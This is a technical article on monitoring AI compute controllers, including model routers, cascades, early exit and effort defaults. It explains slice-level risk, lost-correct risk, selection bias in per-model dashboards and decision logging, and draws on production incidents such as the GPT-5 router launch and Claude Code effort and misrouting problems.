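# Monitoring compute controllers in production: risk by slice, unused options and drift

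## What a compute controller does and why its errors are hard to see

A compute controller is the part of an AI service that decides how much computation to spend on each request. It may pick which of several models answers, set how long a model reasons before answering, or stop a computation early. A controller can be a trained model, a simple rule, or a default value that nobody has changed since launch. Services use controllers because computation costs money and takes time, and because requests vary widely in how much they need. For example, the same service may receive questions about opening hours and liability clauses, and using the strongest available model to answer the question about opening hours would be wasteful.

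A controller's options are the choices open to it, and an option share is the fraction of requests sent to one option. When a controller picks badly, ordinary monitoring tends to miss it. Suppose it sends the liability question to a weak model, which gets the answer wrong. Cost and latency still look good, because the request was cheap and the reply was quick. Nobody ran the stronger model, so nobody learns that it would have answered correctly.

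### The main kinds of controller

A model router chooses a model before any answer exists. Microsoft sells one, a small trained model that assigns each request to a language model from a pool. According to Microsoft, it reads the whole request (the operator's instructions, the user's message, the tool definitions and the conversation so far), estimates which model would do best, and forwards the request to that model. The operator sets a mode that trades quality against price. In the default Balanced mode, Microsoft says, the router considers every model within a small quality range of the best one for that prompt, for example 1% to 2%, and picks the cheapest. Cost mode uses a wider range, such as 5% to 6%, and Quality mode ignores price. The router has not run any of the models at that point, so these ranges can only refer to predicted quality. If the prediction is wrong, the chosen model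 may be worse than the best one by more than the range allows. The router also uses only text to decide, so an attached image doesn't affect the choice even when the image is what makes the request difficult.

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists its inputs as conversation type, complexity, tool needs and explicit intent (such as a user writing "think hard about this"), and its main options as a fast model and a deeper reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including how often users switched models by hand. Many users found it opaque, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI later moved automatic switching into a configuration menu. ChatGPT users now mostly choose a thinking level themselves, but some choices are still automatic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the $200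 plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drops to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level. This fallback is also a controller, but its input is the user's remaining quota, which is unrelated to the difficulty of the next question.

A cascade decides later than a router. It runs the cheap model first, checks the answer, and escalates to the expensive model only if the check fails. The check uses the request, the cheap model's answer and usually some measure of confidence. When a request is escalated, the operator pays for both models. A cascade's main weakness is that a confident wrong answer can pass the check and reach the user.

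Early exit applies the same idea inside a single model. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) let a language model produce each token (a word or piece of a word) from an intermediate layer once its confidence passed a threshold. To measure how much computation early exit could avoid, they tested an idealised rule that exits at the earliest layer that agrees with the last. On news summaries, it used an average of 1.53 of the model's 8 layers per token, and the summaries scored 38.24, against 38.32 for the full model, on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. No service can use this rule in production because it has to compute the last layer to know whether it could have stopped earlier, so a working controller has to guess.

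With reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, the saving comes from cutting the chain short. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupt the chain at set points, ask the model for a provisional answer, and then either return that answer or let the reasoning continue. One of their records shows what is at stake. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Its provisional answers along the way were:

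| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109, so a controller that stops at 512 tokens halves the work and still returns the right answer, while one that stops at 256 returns a wrong answer. Even a rule that waits for two successive answers to agree would stop too early here, at 128 tokens, and return 99, which is Allen's present age. The simplest alternative is a static budget, which applies the same cut-off to every question. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Dong and colleagues found that static budgets saved an average of 20.5% of the generated tokens and a trained stopping rule saved 22.7%.

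Effort settings are the least noticeable kind of controller. The operator sends a level such as low, medium or high with the request, and the model scales its work to match. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the level as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that, in the company's coding tool, the level affects not only reasoning but also how many files the model reads and how much it verifies. If the level is set too low, the error may therefore be a test that the model never ran.

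If a request names no level, a default applies, and defaults differ from model to model. Most Claude models default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists no reasoning as the default for gpt-5.1 and medium as the default for earlier models. Someone chooses the default once, at configuration time, for all requests that name no level. Anthropic says that, within a level, Claude evaluates each request and decides whether to think and how much, and that at medium effort it may skip thinking on simple queries. OpenAI likewise says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any effort setting. The operator can count the reasoning tokens afterwards but has no separate routing rule to inspect.

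### The controller as a policy

One piece of notation covers all of these. Write *x* for a request and *a* for an option. A controller is a policy π, a function that takes *x* and returns an option π(*x*). In a cascade or an early-exit system, *x* includes whatever the computation has produced so far, and the policy chooses afresh at each checkpoint. Every pair of request and option has a loss ℓ(*x*, *a*), which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one in the simplest case, and a cost *c*(*x*, *a*). Averaging over the traffic gives the two numbers that describe a controller:

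risk: R(π) = E[ℓ(*x*, π(*x*))]

expected cost: C(π) = E[*c*(*x*, π(*x*))]

Some policies are random and pick each option with a certain probability. The probability of the option picked is called its propensity, and it matters for estimating from a log what the other options would have done.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) define the design problem roughly as finding the policy with the highest expected accuracy whose expected computation stays within a budget. Their options are numbers of sampled answers, from 1 to 16, with a majority vote at the end. Some mathematics questions are answered correctly on the first sample, some improve steeply with more samples, and some stay wrong however many samples are drawn. The best policy gives each question the option with the highest accuracy minus λ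 times its computation, where λ is the weight placed on computation. Finding that option requires the accuracy of every option on every question, which is feasible for a few hundred benchmark questions but impractical in production, so they train a small classifier to predict the right option from easily computed features of the text. On competition mathematics with DeepSeek-V3 and an average of two samples per question, the classifier reached 56.2% accuracy, against 51.7% for uniform allocation and 57.1% for the ideal allocation.

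That is a good result, but the objective is an average over all inputs. It has no term for individual slices (defined subsets of traffic, such as one language or one product). A policy can therefore meet the objective while doing badly on legal questions, if spending the money on other questions produces more correct answers.

### A running example

The later calculations use an invented service with round numbers to make them easier to follow. The service receives 100,000 requests a day and has two options, a model that uses little compute and one that uses a lot. Its traffic falls into three slices.

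| Slice | Share of traffic | Cheap model's error rate | Expensive model's error rate | Share sent to cheap model | Slice risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70% | 4% | 3% | 90% | 3.9% |
| Code | 20% | 20% | 8% | 30% | 11.6% |
| Legal | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 11.5% |

The risk of a slice is the average of the two models' error rates, weighted by the share of requests each model handles. For code, that is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 8% = 11.6%. Weighting the slices by their traffic gives an overall risk of 0.7 × 3.9% + 0.2 × 11.6% + 0.1 × 11.5% = 6.2%, or 6,200 wrong answers a day. The cheap model handles 70,000 of the 100,000 requests. If the expensive model handled everything, the risk would be 4.7%, so saving money with the cheap model lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

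The example assumes that routing within a slice is random, so the everyday requests sent to the cheap model are no easier than those sent to the expensive one. Real routers are designed not to route at random. Microsoft's router sends a prompt to a small model because the prompt looks easy, so the small model's error rate on the requests it receives will be lower than it would be on the requests sent elsewhere.

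### Lost-correct risk

Risk counts every wrong answer, including those to questions that no option could have answered correctly. Dong and colleagues use a narrower measure, lost-correct risk, to isolate the harm that comes from saving computation. It is the share of all requests that full computation answers correctly and the controller's choice does not. Full computation is what the service would do if it saved nothing, which is the complete chain of reasoning in their study and the expensive model in the running example.

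The fall in accuracy against full computation can never exceed this quantity. Let F = 1 when full computation is correct and S = 1 when the served answer is correct. Then:

accuracy of full computation = P(F=1, S=1) + P(F=1, S=0)

accuracy of the controller = P(F=1, S=1) + P(F=0, S=1)

Subtracting one line from the other gives a fall in accuracy of P(F=1, S=0) − P(F=0, S=1). The first term is the lost-correct risk. The second is the probability of a lucky gain, for example when an early exit returns a correct answer that further reasoning would have changed to a wrong one. Since a probability cannot be negative, the fall in accuracy cannot exceed the lost-correct risk.

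A low lost-correct risk keeps any fall in accuracy small, but accuracy can hold steady even when that risk is high. Suppose a controller wrongly answers 3% of requests that full computation would get right, and correctly answers a different 3% that full computation would get wrong. Its average accuracy is the same as full computation's, but at 100,000 requests a day it introduces 3,000 new errors.

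In the running example, the lost-correct risk is at least 1.5%, because accuracy falls by that much. It could be as high as 3.97% if the expensive model would have correctly answered every request that the cheap model got wrong. The error rates in the table, even if exact, cannot determine where the risk falls in that range, because that depends on whether the two models fail on the same requests. Measuring this requires running both models on the same requests.

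A service without labelled answers can use a cruder measure, the rate at which its answers differ from the full model's. Schuster and colleagues calibrate their early exits by limiting either the added error against reference answers or the early output's departure from the full model's output, and the second method needs no labels. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two answers differ on every lost request, so the rate of disagreement is an upper limit on lost-correct risk. This limit is often loose because two differently worded answers can both be right.

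### Partial feedback

A benchmark can hold every model's answer to every prompt, but a live service sees only the answer of the model it called. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a router under this restriction, giving it only the score and cost of the model it called for each request. Statisticians call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns a slot machine's payout only by playing it. The router samples among the models during training, but in deployment it always calls the one it rates highest, so it gathers no evidence about how the others would have handled the same prompt.

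The log therefore doesn't show either kind of wrong choice. If the expensive model answers an everyday question correctly, the log records a success but not whether the cheap model would also have answered correctly. In the running example, the expensive model receives 7,000 everyday requests a day, and the cheap model would have answered 6,720 of them correctly. If the cheap model gets a legal question wrong, the log may record a failure, but the entry looks the same as one for a question neither model could answer. Some bad choices are easy to notice because they return an error, as when a prompt is too long for the chosen model, but a wrong answer is returned in the same way as a correct one.

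Errors are a little easier to see in cascades and early exits. When a cascade escalates, it has already produced an answer with less compute, so the operator can check later whether the escalation was necessary. When it accepts that first answer, it never produces the one that takes more compute, and the operator has nothing to compare. The operator can therefore detect wasted compute in these systems, but not the error that hurts users, which is saving compute by stopping too soon.

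Even logged outcomes can mislead. In the running example, the cheap model makes 3,970 errors on 70,000 requests (5.7%), and the expensive model makes 2,230 errors on 30,000 (7.4%). The expensive model has a lower error rate on every slice but a higher one overall, because the controller sends it the harder requests. An operator who read only the two overall rates might well shift more traffic to the cheap model.

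### Three sources of change

When the risk of a service moves, the cause can lie in the traffic, in an option or in the controller. Traffic changes when users send a different mix of requests, or harder ones. An option changes when the model behind it does. The controller changes when someone retrains it, moves a threshold or edits a default. In the running example, each of these can push the overall risk from 6.2% to the same 6.8%:

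| Source | What happens | Overall risk | Cheap model's option share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Legal questions grow from 10% to 18% of requests, and everyday requests shrink to 62% | 6.8% | 64% |
| Option | The cheap model's error rate on code rises from 20% to 30% | 6.8% | 70% |
| Controller | The share of legal questions sent to the cheap model rises from 10% to 50% | 6.8% | 74% |

Growth in legal traffic doesn't make any slice worse, but a change in the controller raises legal risk from 11.5% to 17.5% while lowering the bill.

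The sources often change together. According to Anthropic's documentation, a team that replaces Claude Opus 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves the effort level unset also gets an effort level one step lower. Managed routers can make such a change without any action by the customer. Microsoft makes the platform responsible for the routing decisions and model versions, and the customer responsible for the mode and the list of permitted models. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that a refresh of the pool added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models, and that customers on the default configuration received these changes without redeploying. Customers who had restricted the router to a chosen subset did not receive them. The response format stayed the same, which is why Christos Panagiotidis, an engineer quoted by InfoQ, says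 that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so an operator who stores that field can at least tell when the option shares changed.

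## How controllers cause drift, with cases from production

Controller-induced drift is a change in outcomes, or in the data each option receives, that the controller's own decisions cause. It can start when someone edits the controller, or when the traffic or a model changes and the controller keeps applying a rule that suited the old conditions. Each model's error rate also depends on the controller, so an operator who uses those rates to diagnose drift may blame the wrong component.

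### Why a dashboard per option misleads

In the running example, the expensive model's observed error rate is 7.4%. Suppose the operator changes the controller to send 99% of everyday requests to the cheap model, up from 90%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests sent to the expensive model | 7,000 | 700 |
| All requests sent to the expensive model | 30,000 | 23,700 |
| Expensive model's errors | 2,230 | 2,041 |
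| Expensive model's observed error rate | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Cheap model's observed error rate | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Overall risk | 6.20% | 6.26% |

The expensive model hasn't changed. Its error rate rises because it no longer receives 6,300 easy requests a day, on which it made few mistakes, but still receives all its code and legal questions. The cheap model's error rate falls because the requests it now receives are easier than its average. Moving these requests adds 63 wrong answers a day, because their error rate is now 4% instead of 3%. An operator who relied on the two models' overall error rates would conclude that the expensive model was getting worse.

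For a controller with policy π, the dashboard estimates E[ℓ(*x*, *a*) | π(*x*) = *a*], the average loss of option *a* on the requests the controller sends it. The option's average loss on all traffic is E[ℓ(*x*, *a*)]. A change in π can change the first quantity without changing the second.

This selection effect can also hide a real fault. Suppose the expensive model's error rate on legal questions rises from 10% to 13%, and in the same week the controller starts sending only 70% of everyday requests to the cheap model. The expensive model now receives 21,000 everyday requests, so its observed error rate on the dashboard falls from 7.4% to 6.6%, even though risk on legal questions rises from 11.5% to 14.2%.

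Splitting the dashboard by slice solves the problem only while routing within each slice is random, as the running example assumes. Suppose instead that the router ranks everyday requests by difficulty and sends the easiest 90% to the cheap model, which gets 3% of them wrong. On the next 9% of requests, the cheap model would get 8% wrong and the expensive model 5%. On the hardest 1%, the expensive model gets 10% wrong. If the operator moves the cut-off from 90% to 99%, the cheap model's observed error rate rises from 3% to 3.5% and the expensive model's from 5.5% to 10%. Both models look worse, although neither has changed and the slice's risk has risen only from 3.3% to 3.5%.

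The operator can check whether a model itself has changed by running a fixed set of test requests through it at regular intervals, bypassing the controller. Comparing models on current traffic requires audits, which run several options on a random sample of requests.

### A threshold that no longer fits the traffic

Many controllers compute a score for each request and compare it with a cut-off. The operator chooses the cut-off using past requests, so how well it works depends on how closely the score tracked error in that sample.

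Suppose the router in the running example recognises legal questions by their contract vocabulary. Tenants then start using the service and ask in plain words whether a landlord may keep a deposit. If half of all legal questions now take this form, and the router treats them as everyday requests, it sends 90% of them to the cheap model. The cheap model's share of the legal slice then rises from 10% to 50% and legal risk reaches 17.5%, even though nobody has changed the router.

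The operator can detect this drift by tracking the share of legal requests that the router sends to the cheap model, which doesn't require scored answers. This works only if the slice labels don't come from the router. If the operator uses the router's classification, the tenants' questions count as everyday requests. The legal slice then appears to shrink by half while its risk stays at 11.5%, everyday risk rises from 3.9% to 5.2%, and the operator looks for the fault in the wrong place.

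There is little public evidence of badly set thresholds. The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced changes to the router's "decision boundary" so that users would get the right model more often (quoted in Willison, 2025). This implies that the first setting sent some requests to the wrong model, but the statement doesn't show how many, or whether real traffic differed from the traffic OpenAI had tested.

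### An option updated under an unchanged controller

A cut-off also depends on how good each model was when someone set the cut-off. Suppose a cascade accepts the cheap model's answer whenever its confidence exceeds 80%. If an update makes the model more confident without making it more accurate, more wrong answers pass the check. The cascade also escalates less often, so cost and latency improve. An operator who logs the model version with every response can see that the escalation rate fell on the day the version changed, which is a good reason to rerun the fixed test set.

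An update that improves the cheap model also leaves the controller out of date. The controller keeps escalating requests that the cheap model can now handle, which wastes money but doesn't harm users.

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company had intended the update to improve response length, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. No controller caused the increase. An operator can count flags on all live traffic because doing so doesn't require correct answers or a second model for comparison. The count would probably have missed an update that made answers wrong but not objectionable.

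OpenAI's router had been sending sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, reported that it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and began routing them to the fast model instead. The new rule is sound as long as the two models perform equally well on these conversations. If a later update made the fast model worse at them, it would affect a small group of users who particularly need a good answer, but average performance would barely change. To detect this, OpenAI would have to rerun a test set of such conversations with each new version of the fast model.

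### A changed default

Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, never choose an effort level. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to this and two other changes:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Deliberate trade-off |
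| Earlier reasoning cleared from sessions after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | Fault in the implementation |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Less verbose output | Deliberate change with an undetected loss |

Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much lower latency on most tasks. Anthropic accepted this trade-off and explained the change to users in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. After 34 days, it restored the old default and called the change the wrong trade-off.

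A small average loss can come from a large loss on a few tasks. A drop of one percentage point overall could mean a drop of ten points on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest. Anthropic has not published a breakdown that would show whether this happened. It could have kept a random fraction of users on high effort and compared them with the other users, separately on easy and hard tasks. That comparison would also have provided a baseline for judging the complaints. Users who choose high effort themselves are a poor substitute for a random group because they probably bring harder work.

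In the case of the length instruction, Anthropic didn't know that the change would do harm. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Running the broader set before release would have exposed the problem, which the narrower tests had missed.

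ChatGPT's thinking times have also changed both by choice and by mistake. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company introduced a thinking-time setting in September 2025 and made Standard the default, replacing the longer Extended level that Plus subscribers had been getting. On January 10, 2026, it shortened Standard and Light thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. The same update unintentionally shortened Extended thinking, which OpenAI did not restore until February 4.

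One release contained both a deliberate trade-off and a fault, and the fault affected people who had explicitly asked for more thinking. A chart of reasoning tokens per request, with a separate line for each level, would have shown the Extended line fall on January 10. The drop wouldn't prove that answers had become worse, but it would show that the system had stopped providing the extra thinking those users had selected.

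A fixed test can miss a changed default. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a practitioner's article from October 2026, describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that runs the same 78 questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day. The tracker sets the effort level explicitly, so a change in the default wouldn't affect its results. That month, a widely read post suggested that Opus 5.5 had become worse. The tracker had shown no change up to the day before the post, and Tech Trenches treats the complaint as unsettled. To catch changed defaults, an operator needs two versions of the fixed test, one that sets the effort level and one that leaves it out as ordinary users do.

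### Session routing that keeps a user on a bad path

Some services keep all the messages of a conversation on one server or model, so a bad first choice also affects the later messages.

Suppose the 100,000 daily requests in the running example come from 10,000 users who send ten each, and the router misdirects 1% of requests. If it routes each request independently, about 960 users get a bad reply, and nearly all of them get only one. If it makes one routing choice per user, 100 users get ten bad replies each. The error rate per request is the same, but a user whose whole conversation is misdirected can't get a good reply by asking again.

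Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault of this kind. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The misrouted requests got worse answers. This router chose between groups of servers rather than amounts of computation, so it was not strictly a compute controller, but a compute controller can fail in the same way.

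At first the fault sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, caused many more short requests to be misrouted. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server.

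The misrouting rate also varied by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Anthropic's models, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, or four requests in a million. Users on different platforms could therefore give conflicting reports that were all accurate.

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and small trial deployments, but none of these caught the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things had gone wrong. Two unrelated bugs in late August caused other symptoms at different rates, so the reports seemed to have no common cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not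 immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

Even with better tests, the misrouting would have been hard to detect from the average error rate. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If their error rate was 20 percentage points higher, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised the average by 0.16 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Misrouting 16% would have raised it by 3.2 points.

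The number of short requests that reached long-context servers would have been a much simpler signal, available from the first day. It should have been close to zero, and counting it takes only two logged fields, request length and server type, with no judgement about the quality of the answer. Counting misrouted messages per session would also have identified the users whom sticky routing hit hardest. After the incident, Anthropic committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which also tests how requests are routed to the model.

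A Claude Code bug in the spring of 2026 trapped sessions in a similar way by discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, because the cached copy of the conversation would have expired and sending less text would make resuming cheaper. Instead, the code cleared the reasoning on every later turn until the session ended. The model kept losing track of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

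This bug was in a measure designed to save computation, but it probably increased computation instead. The repeated clearing caused later requests to miss the cache, and Anthropic believes this explains separate reports of usage limits draining too quickly. A chart of cache misses for sessions resumed after an idle hour would have exposed the bug, as would a count of the reasoning blocks left in each request. Overall averages were much less useful because most sessions never met the condition. Code reviews, automated tests and the company's internal use all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it difficult to reproduce, so engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

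### A controller retrained on logs it shaped

Operators often want to retrain a controller on recent traffic. Feedback in the log is partial, because it covers only the options the old controller chose. If the training method ignores the missing outcomes, the old controller's choices can bias the new one's estimates of how well each option works.

Suppose the router in the running example sends the cheap model the easiest tenth of legal questions, and the cheap model gets only 5% of them wrong. The expensive model handles the rest and gets slightly more than 10% wrong. A new router trained only on the average error rate for each slice and model would rank the cheap model higher for legal questions. It would then send the cheap model the whole slice, and that model's error rate on legal questions would rise to 25%.

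If someone scores the answers, the next round of training can correct this mistake, because the log now includes the cheap model's failures. The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If a router wrongly rates the expensive model as no better on some kind of question, it stops sending those questions to that model and never collects the evidence that would change the rating. Retraining on more data of the same kind makes the router more confident but no more accurate.

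The choice of feedback can make drift worse. OpenAI's system card says the GPT-5 router was trained on manual switches between models, preference rates and measured correctness. When a user switches to a stronger model, that is useful evidence about the first answer. But a user who doesn't notice a mistake in a legal answer has no reason to switch, so a router that relied heavily on switching would learn to avoid visible errors more than hidden ones. This mechanism follows from how the data arises, but public accounts of the router, including the system card, contain no confirmed case of it.

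An operator can look for this kind of drift by comparing how often the router picks each option in each slice before and after every retraining. If the cheap model's share of legal questions keeps rising but scores on randomly routed requests don't improve, the router is probably learning from its own selections. The random requests are essential to this check because the router didn't choose which model answered them.

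### Users who change their behaviour

Users learn what a controller responds to. If users discover that "think hard about this" works on a router like GPT-5's and add it to every message, the phrase no longer separates hard questions from easy ones. The router then gives easy requests more computation, and an operator who tightens the threshold to control costs takes computation away from people who never learned the phrase. Operators could detect this by tracking the share of messages that contain the phrase, separately for new and long-standing users.

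Other users leave. In the running example, suppose half of the people with legal questions get poor answers and stop asking. Legal requests fall from 10,000 to 5,000 a day, and overall risk falls from 6.2% to 5.9%, although no question gets a better answer than before. Complaints also fall, because the users who got poor answers have left. The operator can detect this from the number of requests in each slice and the rate at which its users return.

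Manual overrides produce a milder version of the same effect. When experienced users start choosing the expensive model themselves, the remaining automatic traffic may contain fewer hard questions, so the router appears to improve. But experience with Claude Code suggests that this kind of adaptation is limited, since most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the alternative more prominent. An operator can't count on users to correct a bad default, and a low rate of overrides doesn't show that users are content with it.

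### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and made it the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT. The router failed on its first day. Altman said it was out of service for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). He did not say what happened to requests during the outage. Since users noticed a drop in quality, many requests that needed the reasoning model presumably went to the fast one.

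Monitoring the share of requests that reached the reasoning model would have exposed such a failure within minutes, without anyone scoring an answer. Users had no equivalent signal, but Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. That would at least let them tell whether a weak answer came from the reasoning model or from another model.

*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) covered the reaction. On August 12 OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, while still recommending Auto for most people. Over the following year it gradually withdrew automatic switching. It removed the feature for Free users in December 2025, citing wider choice, moved it into a configuration menu in March 2026, and announced on September 14 that it was retiring it for Plus and Pro subscribers. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for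 safety purposes.

This evidence does not establish that the router chose badly. The outage on the first day is confirmed, but OpenAI has not published error rates for automatic switching before or after its removal. OpenAI made a deliberate product decision to remove it, and the removal may have helped some users and harmed others.

The change also left a controller in place, because from December a Free user's question went to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless the user selected Thinking. That rule works well only for people who know when a question is difficult. The share of Free requests that reached a reasoning model before and after the change would show how much computation the rule saved. To learn whether it also led to more wrong answers, OpenAI would have to run the reasoning model on a random sample of the questions that Instant answered. Comparing the two models' observed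 error rates wouldn't be enough, because users now decide which questions each model receives.

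## Logging each decision and estimating unused options from the log

An ordinary service log records which model answered each request, along with the request's cost and latency. If the operator also logs the probability that the controller would pick each option, they can estimate how a rarely used option would have performed on the whole slice. They do this by weighting the few requests that reached that option so that they represent the rest.

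### The decision record

The controller should write one record for each decision, at the moment it decides. The sample below comes from the running example. The router normally sends legal questions to the expensive model, but it sends a random 10% of them to the cheap one.

| Field | Sample value | What the operator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID and time | r-20881, 14:02:07 | Which later score belongs to this decision |
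| Request features | 212 tokens, English, no attachment | What the controller had to go on |
| Slice label | Legal (labeller version 3) | Which part of the traffic the result counts towards |
| Options available | Cheap, expensive | Whether an outage or a setting had removed an option |
| Score for each option | 0.74, 0.91 | How good the controller expected each answer to be |
| Threshold | Cheap if the scores differ by 0.05 or less | How close the decision was |
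| Option chosen | Cheap | What the controller decided |
| Propensity of each option | 0.10, 0.90 | How many similar requests this one represents |
| Versions | Controller 14, cheap model 2026-09-18, prompt 7 | Whether a change in results coincides with a release |
| Option served, reason for any fallback | Cheap, no fallback | Whether the user got what the controller chose |
| Session | s-4471, third request, fresh choice | Whether an earlier choice fixed this one |
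| Cost and latency | $0.002, 1.8 seconds | What the choice saved |
| Outcome | Wrong, scored by a reviewer after six days | Whether the answer was right |
| Chance of being scored | 0.05 | How well the scored requests represent the rest |

The two scores differ by 0.17, so the threshold alone would have selected the expensive model. The cheap model answered only because of the random draw.

An option's propensity is the probability that the router picks it, which is easy to confuse with its score. The expensive model's score of 0.91 is the router's predicted probability that the model's answer will be correct. If the router always picks the option with the higher score, that option's propensity is 1, whatever its score. Propensities are hard to reconstruct later because they depend on the exact scores, settings and code in use at the time. Recording them for every option, including those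 not chosen, lets the operator check that they add up to 1 and see which options had no chance of being picked.

A cascade or an early-exit system makes several decisions per request, so it needs a record for each checkpoint. The propensity of the final outcome is the product of the probabilities of the decisions that led to it. If a controller continues past the first checkpoint with probability 0.9 and stops at the second with probability 0.2, the propensity of stopping at the second is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. For an effort setting, the record should show the chosen level as the option, and whether that level came from the user, the operator or a default.

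The record needs both the option chosen and the option served because they can differ. Suppose the draw picks the expensive model, the call times out, and the service falls back to the cheap one. A log with only the served model would show the cheap model with a propensity of 0.10, as if the draw had picked it. Timeouts probably affect long requests more than short ones, so these fallback answers would distort the estimate. The operator should count such a request under the option the controller drew, which treats timeouts as part of the expensive model's performance.

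The outcome usually arrives later, and the operator joins it to the decision by request ID. Until then, the outcome field should read "not scored". A system that stores missing scores as zeros will count every unreviewed answer as correct.

### What gateways and telemetry standards record

*SEAR* (Zhang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a gateway, which is a service that sits between an application and several model providers. The gateway stores the user, model, provider, region, latency, token counts, cache use and errors for every request. For a sample of requests, a language model judge reads the conversation and fills in about a hundred columns on the subject, the task, the response, the likely cause of any problem, and the quality. Two engineers labelled 300 sessions by hand, and the default judge's entries differed from theirs 9% of the time.

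This log records slices and outcomes in detail, but Zhang and colleagues describe no field for the options the gateway considered, their scores, a threshold or a propensity. So when they look for a cheaper model, they compare each model's plain average over the sessions it happened to receive. For one organisation's simple tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 17.57 out of 18 and the deployed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 17.00. If the Gemini model received easier sessions, its average would overstate its quality.

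To check the result, Zhang and colleagues reran 100 sessions on the Gemini model and compared the answers by hand. Gemini won 12, lost 16 and tied 72, which they call effectively tied quality, at 90% lower input prices and 92% lower output prices. But with only 100 sessions, the 95% interval for wins minus losses runs from about −14 to +6 percentage points, so Gemini could still be substantially worse. The rerun is still better evidence than the averages because both models answered the same requests.

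SEAR also shows that slice labels are less reliable when they have to be produced immediately. A small model that labels requests before routing got 72% of the categorical labels right, while the full judge got 91%. An operator should store the quick label, because it may explain the controller's choice, but measure risk with the full judge's slower, more accurate label.

The main shared standard for such records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data. Its *Gen AI* page lists attributes for the requested model, the model that responded, token counts (with reasoning tokens separate), the conversation and any evaluation score. It has no attribute for the candidate options, the router's scores, the propensity or the monetary cost. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends but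 does not require recording the name of the model that responded.

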